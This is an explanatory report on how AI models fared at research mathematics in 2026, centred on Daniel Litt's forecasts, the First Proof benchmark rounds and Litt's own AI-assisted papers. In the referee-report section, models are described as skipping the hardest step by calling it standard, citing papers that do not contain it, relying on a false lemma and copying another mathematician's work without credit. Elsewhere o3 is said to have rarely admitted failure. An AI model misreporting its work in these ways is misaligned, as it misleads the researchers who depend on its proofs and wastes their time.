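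OpenAI had at first included question 2 on its list too, but dropped it after mathematicians examined the proof. That left at least five proofs that the company believed were right, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). A leading company had therefore released a false proof as probably correct, even though its own experts had been reading the proofs. By contrast, on the four questions Aletheia did not solve, it either reported that it had found no solution or returned nothing, so nobody had to check a false proof.

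It is unclear how much of this the systems did alone. OpenAI said its work had "limited human supervision", which included suggesting that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. The introduction to a guest post by Kolda, a First Proof organizer, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* says such human input is strictly against the project's rules. But the organizers had no way to enforce any rules, and they neither checked whether the systems had worked alone nor graded the answers.

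Peli Grietzer, who writes about AI and mathematics, replied to Litt that his forecast had been about right for public models. The organizers' one-shot tests of public systems support this well, since they had produced correct answers only to questions 9 and 10. Scientific American also wrote that the companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models. On this view, Litt accurately judged the tools he could use but underestimated how far ahead the companies' internal systems were. This only partly defends the forecast, since a forecast about AI in general has to allow for systems its author hasn't seen.

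### The graded rounds

The organizers fixed most of these flaws in their next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They ran every system themselves, with no human help, on ten new problems. They admitted only models the public could use and scaffolds built on those models. Thirty specialists then graded the anonymous solutions as journal referees would.

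For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a solution that passed. The organizers had chosen problems that several models failed in preliminary tests, so the set was harder for models than a random sample would have been. One solution, to a problem about random heat flow, used a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a metric geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT.

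The referees' reports also show why false proofs take so long to check. The systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest one, sometimes by calling it standard or citing a paper that did not contain it. On a problem about weighted sums of coin flips, one scaffold's whole proof depended on a comparison lemma that it attributed to the literature. The lemma was false, and the referees had to construct a counterexample to show this. Another system argued at length that the answer to a question was "no" when it was "yes".

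Some of the successes fit Litt's point about knowledge. Three systems solved a problem that Richard Schwartz of Brown University had adapted from his own theorem on paper Möbius bands, all by translating his published proof to the new setting. One copied his terminology and even the letters in his diagrams without citing him. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew the original proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

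By October 2026, public systems had passed the level of February's internal systems, although on different problems. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems with a single query each, for $36 in total, and that the best scaffold solved nine. That round also introduced negative marks, so a wrong answer scored lower than no answer.

Companies were now producing proofs faster than referees could read them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI release that month with results on 372 open problems. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. A computer had checked complete proofs for 42% of the problems, so people didn't have to read those proofs. Somebody still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original questions, and nobody had yet done so.

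### The revision of February 2026

Litt changed his mind soon after the first round of First Proof, partly because he found that GPT-5.2 often reported that it could not solve a problem, which o3 had almost never done. He had asked about this behaviour in July. It can make a model useful even if the model solves no more problems than before. In the illustration above, using the model that was right 30% of the time and never reported failure took 5.5 hours per lemma. If it reported half of its failures, each lemma would take 0.65 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.8 hours, slightly less than working alone. GPT-5.2 was also solving more problems, and Litt used its Pro version to fill in proofs for a paper.

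He also revised his view of a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Litt had given 3-to-1 odds that by early 2030 no AI system would be able to write, on its own, papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal. The system would have to do it repeatedly, for at most about $100,000 a paper, a rough estimate of the cost of a human-written one.

In January he had told Epoch AI that the 25% chance implied by those odds felt "a little bit low". In February he wrote that he expected to lose, and he conceded six months later.

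## Models at work in Litt's own papers, and the judgments of 2026

In his April 2026 talk, Litt described four recent pieces of work in which he had used AI models, and explained which parts he had done and which the models had done. He chose the examples, but he also told the audience about failed attempts.

### The rank of a map on cubic threefolds

The first example comes from a paper about a version of a question by Jean-Pierre Serre. Five "exceptional" symmetry groups, G₂, F₄, E₆, E₇ and E₈, don't belong to any of the infinite families that contain the other simple groups of their kind. The question is whether each of them arises from a family of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Moving around a loop in the family, from one shape back to itself, may rearrange that shape's topological features, and the rearrangements from all such loops generate a group. Earlier work had produced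 four of the exceptional groups this way. Krämer, Litt and Maculan (2026), in *E₆-local systems from cubic threefolds*, produced the fifth, E₆.

A cubic threefold is the three-dimensional set of solutions of a cubic equation. The lines it contains form a surface, F, from which the three authors built E₆. Litt told his audience that the three had proved this result, their main theorem, without AI.

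They used AI for two side results. One is about a linear map attached to F. Its inputs form a 55-dimensional space, built from the ten independent ways of deforming F, and its outputs lie in a 51-dimensional space. The map's rank, which is the dimension of the set of outputs it reaches, is therefore at most 51. At first, they could show only that the rank for a general threefold is 50 or 51.

The lower bound comes from the threefold x₀³ + x₁³ + x₂³ + x₃³ + x₄³ = 0, because the rank for a general threefold is at least as large as for a special one. Here the ten deformations correspond to the ten products of three different variables, such as x₀x₁x₂, and the 55 inputs correspond to pairs of these products:

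- Ten pairs consist of a product and itself, and 30 consist of two products that share two variables. Each of these 40 pairs adds one to the rank.
- The other 15 pairs share only one variable. They form five groups of three, one for each shared variable. The map sends the sum of the three pairs in a group to zero, so each group adds two to the rank instead of three.

The total is 40 + 10 = 50. Litt reported that no model could do this computation correctly without help, although ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, or later versions, could do it with some guidance.

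No model could prove unaided that the rank is at most 50 either, and the authors had failed after an hour or two. They then looked at the dual map, which has the same rank but goes in the opposite direction, starting from a 51-dimensional space. If the rank is 50, the dual map must send exactly one direction in that space to zero. Computations in examples suggested which one. Pairs of a line on the threefold and a point on that line form a three-dimensional space, which maps to the threefold by sending each pair to its point. This map is locally one-to-one near most lines but degenerates along certain lines, called lines of the second type. These lines form a curve in F, and the authors conjectured that the dual map sends the equation of this curve to zero.

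They asked Gemini Deep Think to prove or disprove the conjecture. It returned an essentially correct proof that combined several somewhat obscure facts about cubic threefolds. The rank is therefore exactly 50.

The authors' conjecture had made the problem much easier, and Litt thought that existing tools could not have found this geometric explanation on their own. GPT-5 Pro had also needed a hint to find its counterexample in 2025, but Litt already knew the answer in that case. This time nobody knew the answer beforehand, and finding the hint was itself research.

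The other side result is about line bundles on F. A line bundle attaches a one-dimensional space to each point, and a section of the bundle picks an element of each of these spaces. The authors had shown that, for a general bundle of a certain type, the sections never all vanish at the same point of the special curve. With help from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's scaffold, they extended this to every point of F. The argument in the paper is short:

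1. Start with one particular bundle of this type, which has ten independent sections. They correspond to the skew-symmetric forms on a five-dimensional space, and the directions in that space are the points of the projective space that contains the threefold.
2. Deform the bundle slightly in a direction v. Only six of the ten sections survive, namely the forms that give zero whenever one of their inputs is v.
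3. All six vanish at the point of F that represents a line exactly when the line passes through the point v.
4. Choose v outside the threefold. No line on the threefold passes through it, so the six sections never vanish together. The same is then true for a general bundle of this type.

Krämer and colleagues acknowledge Aletheia's and Deep Think's help with the two proofs, but do not separate the models' ideas from their own.

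Litt called this use of models a "luxury good". The paper did not need either result, but both answered natural questions, and the authors might not have added them without the models. Many similar attempts to strengthen the paper failed, and the authors had to sort through dozens of pages of wrong arguments, which was difficult and unpleasant. Litt did not count the attempts or the hours, so it is unclear from his account whether the models saved time. His account does suggest that they had improved since April 2025, when every proof he got for his own basic lemmas was fatally flawed.

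### Computer searches for examples

Litt also used a model to write code for a search involving character varieties. Given a sphere with several punctures, one can assign a matrix to the loop around each puncture so that the matrices multiply to the identity and each belongs to a prescribed conjugacy class. Up to a change of coordinates, these assignments form a space called a character variety. Some of its pieces may extend to infinity, while others are compact, meaning they close up like a sphere. Litt wanted to know which compact pieces exist.

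If the matrices come from a compact group, the whole space is compact, so the interesting cases involve other groups. Mathematicians already knew some examples. Charlie Wu found more and partly classified them using objects he called crest variations.

Litt described finding crest variations as an artisanal process. Over the winter break of 2025 he used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write tools that searched for them. The tools found thousands of essentially different examples, which helped him formulate conjectures for work still in progress. He said the code was extremely low quality, but that six months before the talk he would barely have considered such a search.

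Bugs are less of a problem in this search than they would be in a proof. A bug might produce false examples and suggest a false conjecture, but the conjecture would still need a proof before anyone relied on it. Litt told Epoch AI in January that models fail when he asks them to look for interesting examples in a loop. This search is consistent with that, because Codex only had to write a program for a search that Litt had already designed.

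Another search answered a question about unitary matrices, which are complex matrices that preserve lengths. A list of conjugacy classes is rigid if there are only finitely many ways, up to a change of coordinates, to choose a matrix from each class so that their product is the identity. For invertible complex matrices, Nicholas Katz found an operation called middle convolution that turns a rigid list into one with smaller matrices. One can repeat this until the matrices are 1×1, then reverse the steps to recover the original list. Belkale (2020), in *Rigid local systems and the multiplicative eigenvalue problem*, asked whether one can always choose the operation so that it turns unitary matrices into smaller unitary matrices.

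Litt and his collaborator Josh Lam showed that the answer is no. Their counterexample has five classes of 16×16 unitary matrices, whose eigenvalues are powers of ζ = e^(2πi/100):

| Class | Eigenvalues | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | ζ⁻¹⁵ once, ζ 15 times | 256 − (1² + 15²) = 30 |
| C₂, C₃ and C₄ | ζ⁻⁸ 8 times, ζ⁸ 8 times | 256 − (8² + 8²) = 128 each |
| C₅ | ζ⁻⁴ 12 times, ζ¹² 4 times | 256 − (12² + 4²) = 96 |

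The five matrices have 30 + 3 × 128 + 96 = 510 free parameters. The condition that they multiply to the identity removes 255 of these, not 256, because their determinants already multiply to 1. Changes of coordinates remove another 255, which leaves none, as rigidity requires. The usual form of this test adds the squares of the multiplicities, which gives 226 + 3 × 128 + 160 = 770 = 3 × 16² + 2.

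The count does not show that any solution exists. To show that, Lam and Litt used results of Mehta and Seshadri that turn the problem into one about subspaces. For each class, one places a subspace of a given dimension in the 16-dimensional space, then asks whether a change of coordinates can carry almost any such arrangement to almost any other. If it can, the arrangements have a "dense open orbit". A computer search looked for lists with the right number of parameters that middle convolution could not reduce.

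Litt illustrated the remaining step with two points and two lines in a plane. These have eight parameters, as many as the changes of coordinates on the projective plane, but no dense open orbit. The line through the two points meets the two given lines in two more points. The cross-ratio of these four points, a number calculated from their positions, stays the same under every change of coordinates, so arrangements with different cross-ratios can't be carried to each other.

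Litt asked ChatGPT 5.4 Pro to test the candidates for a dense open orbit, rather than writing code to do it himself. By his account, the model played no other part in the discovery. Its answer is easy to check. For the 16×16 example, one can choose five random subspaces of the right dimensions and solve 255 linear equations in 255 unknowns. If zero is the only solution, a dense open orbit exists.

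### The race in Bonn

In December 2025 Litt visited Lam in Bonn to finish a paper. The draft only sketched the proofs of two lemmas. GPT-5.2 Pro had just come out, so Litt gave it the draft and raced it to write complete proofs.

Litt won, but both machine proofs, which he credited to Codex, were essentially correct. He preferred one proof's argument for a step to his own, so he used it in the paper.

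The paper was probably Lam and Litt (2026), *p-Curvature and Non-Abelian Cohomology*, which appeared the following month. It extends Katz's theorem on p-curvature, which o3 or o4-mini could not reliably state in April 2025. Katz's proof ends by showing that certain matrices have whole-number entries and preserve a notion of length. Only finitely many matrices can satisfy both conditions, because a bounded region contains only finitely many points with whole-number coordinates. Lam and Litt replace the vector spaces in this argument with spaces of representations, which are curved, so they need a new version of each step.

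A sketch already contains the main idea of a proof, so this was an easier test than proving a lemma without one. It was also easy to grade, because Litt was working out the same proofs himself. Speed may not matter much in practice, since a mathematician can do something else while a model works.

Litt was more cautious about using models to write. He covered the title of that part of his talk with hazard symbols, but called models "OK editors" and showed Codex's line-by-line comments on a section of a paper. Comments from specialized review tools were often wrong or nitpicky, though he considered the nitpicking good.

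### Pixton's estimate

Aaron Pixton, a University of Michigan mathematician whose work includes algebraic geometry, reached a similar view of models' everyday usefulness. His *Large Language Models in Math* (August 2026) estimates that they sped up his research by at most about 15%. Models helped him most with coding and literature searches, but these had never taken up much of his time, and the main bottleneck was his own understanding.

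Pixton found models good at sanity checks, such as spotting a simple counterexample to something he was unsure about. He could see at a glance whether the answer was useful. He found the models poor at explaining papers, because their summaries either buried the important points in detail or left out essential hypotheses.

He also described a model's four-step argument that took more of his time than it saved. The first step contained a small observation he had missed, but the other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect proofs. He spent a few days trying to repair those three steps, then replaced them with a better argument of his own. He concluded that he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

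The 15% is only an impression, and Litt's warning that mathematicians misreport how much models help applies to it too. Pixton did not think models were weak in general. He admired several of their famous results, but noted that they rarely succeed on problems people have reason to believe are hard. He also works on open-ended tasks, such as finding a good formula for something, which models seem to handle less well than proving or disproving a given statement.

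### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) presents a shortened version of the proof with comments by nine mathematicians, including Litt.

The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős used a square grid. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the total still grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do better.

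One can treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi and try to replace these numbers with a more complicated number system. Will Sawin explained that this looked unpromising because, with any single system, the natural version of the construction only reproduces Erdős's bound. The model instead used an infinite sequence of larger and larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of this, but considered it "a very scary dynamic".

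OpenAI asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used. He soon concluded that it was correct, and he found it clever and natural. He called it the first autonomous AI result that was "exciting in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator".

Timothy Gowers suggested measuring how hard a proof is by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For each extra bit, a program like the one Litt had imagined for GPT-5 Pro would have to try twice as many hints. Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needed fairly short hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample". He still would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

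Litt asked why a well-known problem had such a short solution. The people working on it may have wrongly believed that Erdős was right, or the solution may have needed ideas from a field they didn't know. He took both explanations as a sign that specialization had kept mathematicians from doing some good research. Melanie Matchett Wood's comments support this view. She thought that a group with the same expertise as the people who studied the model's proof would have found a counterexample if it had worked for as long as they did, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

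He also said that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results had come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. This greatly increases the attention that problems receive. But a list of successes doesn't show how often a model failed, and Wood pointed out that the unit distance result doesn't account for all the times AI has produced a false proof.

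Litt expected fewer such surprises in his own field, where well-known problems usually seem to need new theory instead of a clever argument. AI's impact there had been minimal, though he did not expect this to last long.

In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry, according to the newsletter *Welcome to July 21, 2026* (2026). The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). A counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so a computer can check it given the map and the two points.

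On 1 September the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz posted *Daniel Litt: The Mathematician's Guide to AI*, an interview by Lisha Li. According to the firm's summary, Litt found some AI results impressive, including the unit distance proof, and thought models could grind through calculations, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces, but were still weak at intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions. In January he had told Epoch AI that he would look for interesting new definitions, conjectures and theories as signs that AI was becoming able to do high-quality research. Models had become much better at solving problems between the two interviews, but he still saw much the same gaps.

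### The Riemann hypothesis

Epoch AI had also asked Litt about the Millennium Prize problems. He expected people or AI to solve at most one of them within ten years, and AI to solve none autonomously.

He thought the Riemann hypothesis was the one for which mathematicians had the best idea of what a proof should look like. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed, and it implies that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a known estimate. André Weil had proved an analogous statement for curves over finite fields. If the field has p elements and the curve has g holes, the number of points on the curve differs from p + 1 by at most 2g√p. Some steps in Weil's proof make no sense for the whole numbers, and Litt gave a 15% chance that one of the attempts to make them work would succeed within ten years. Progress in AI had not changed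 his estimate much, because he did not think AI helped with the main obstacles.

About ten months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found the proof "working with Claude", as Yates (2026) reports in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The Lean and Mathlib communities verified the proof, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

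Read strictly, Litt's prediction about autonomous solutions still holds, since Alpöge guided the approach. But it holds only because of the word "autonomously", as Alpöge also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Litt's 15% estimate did worse. Spread evenly over ten years, it implies a chance of just over 1% in the first ten months. Strictly, the estimate applied only to proofs modelled on Weil's, but Litt gave it when asked how likely a solution was, and his reason for not increasing it was that AI did not help with the main bottlenecks. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.
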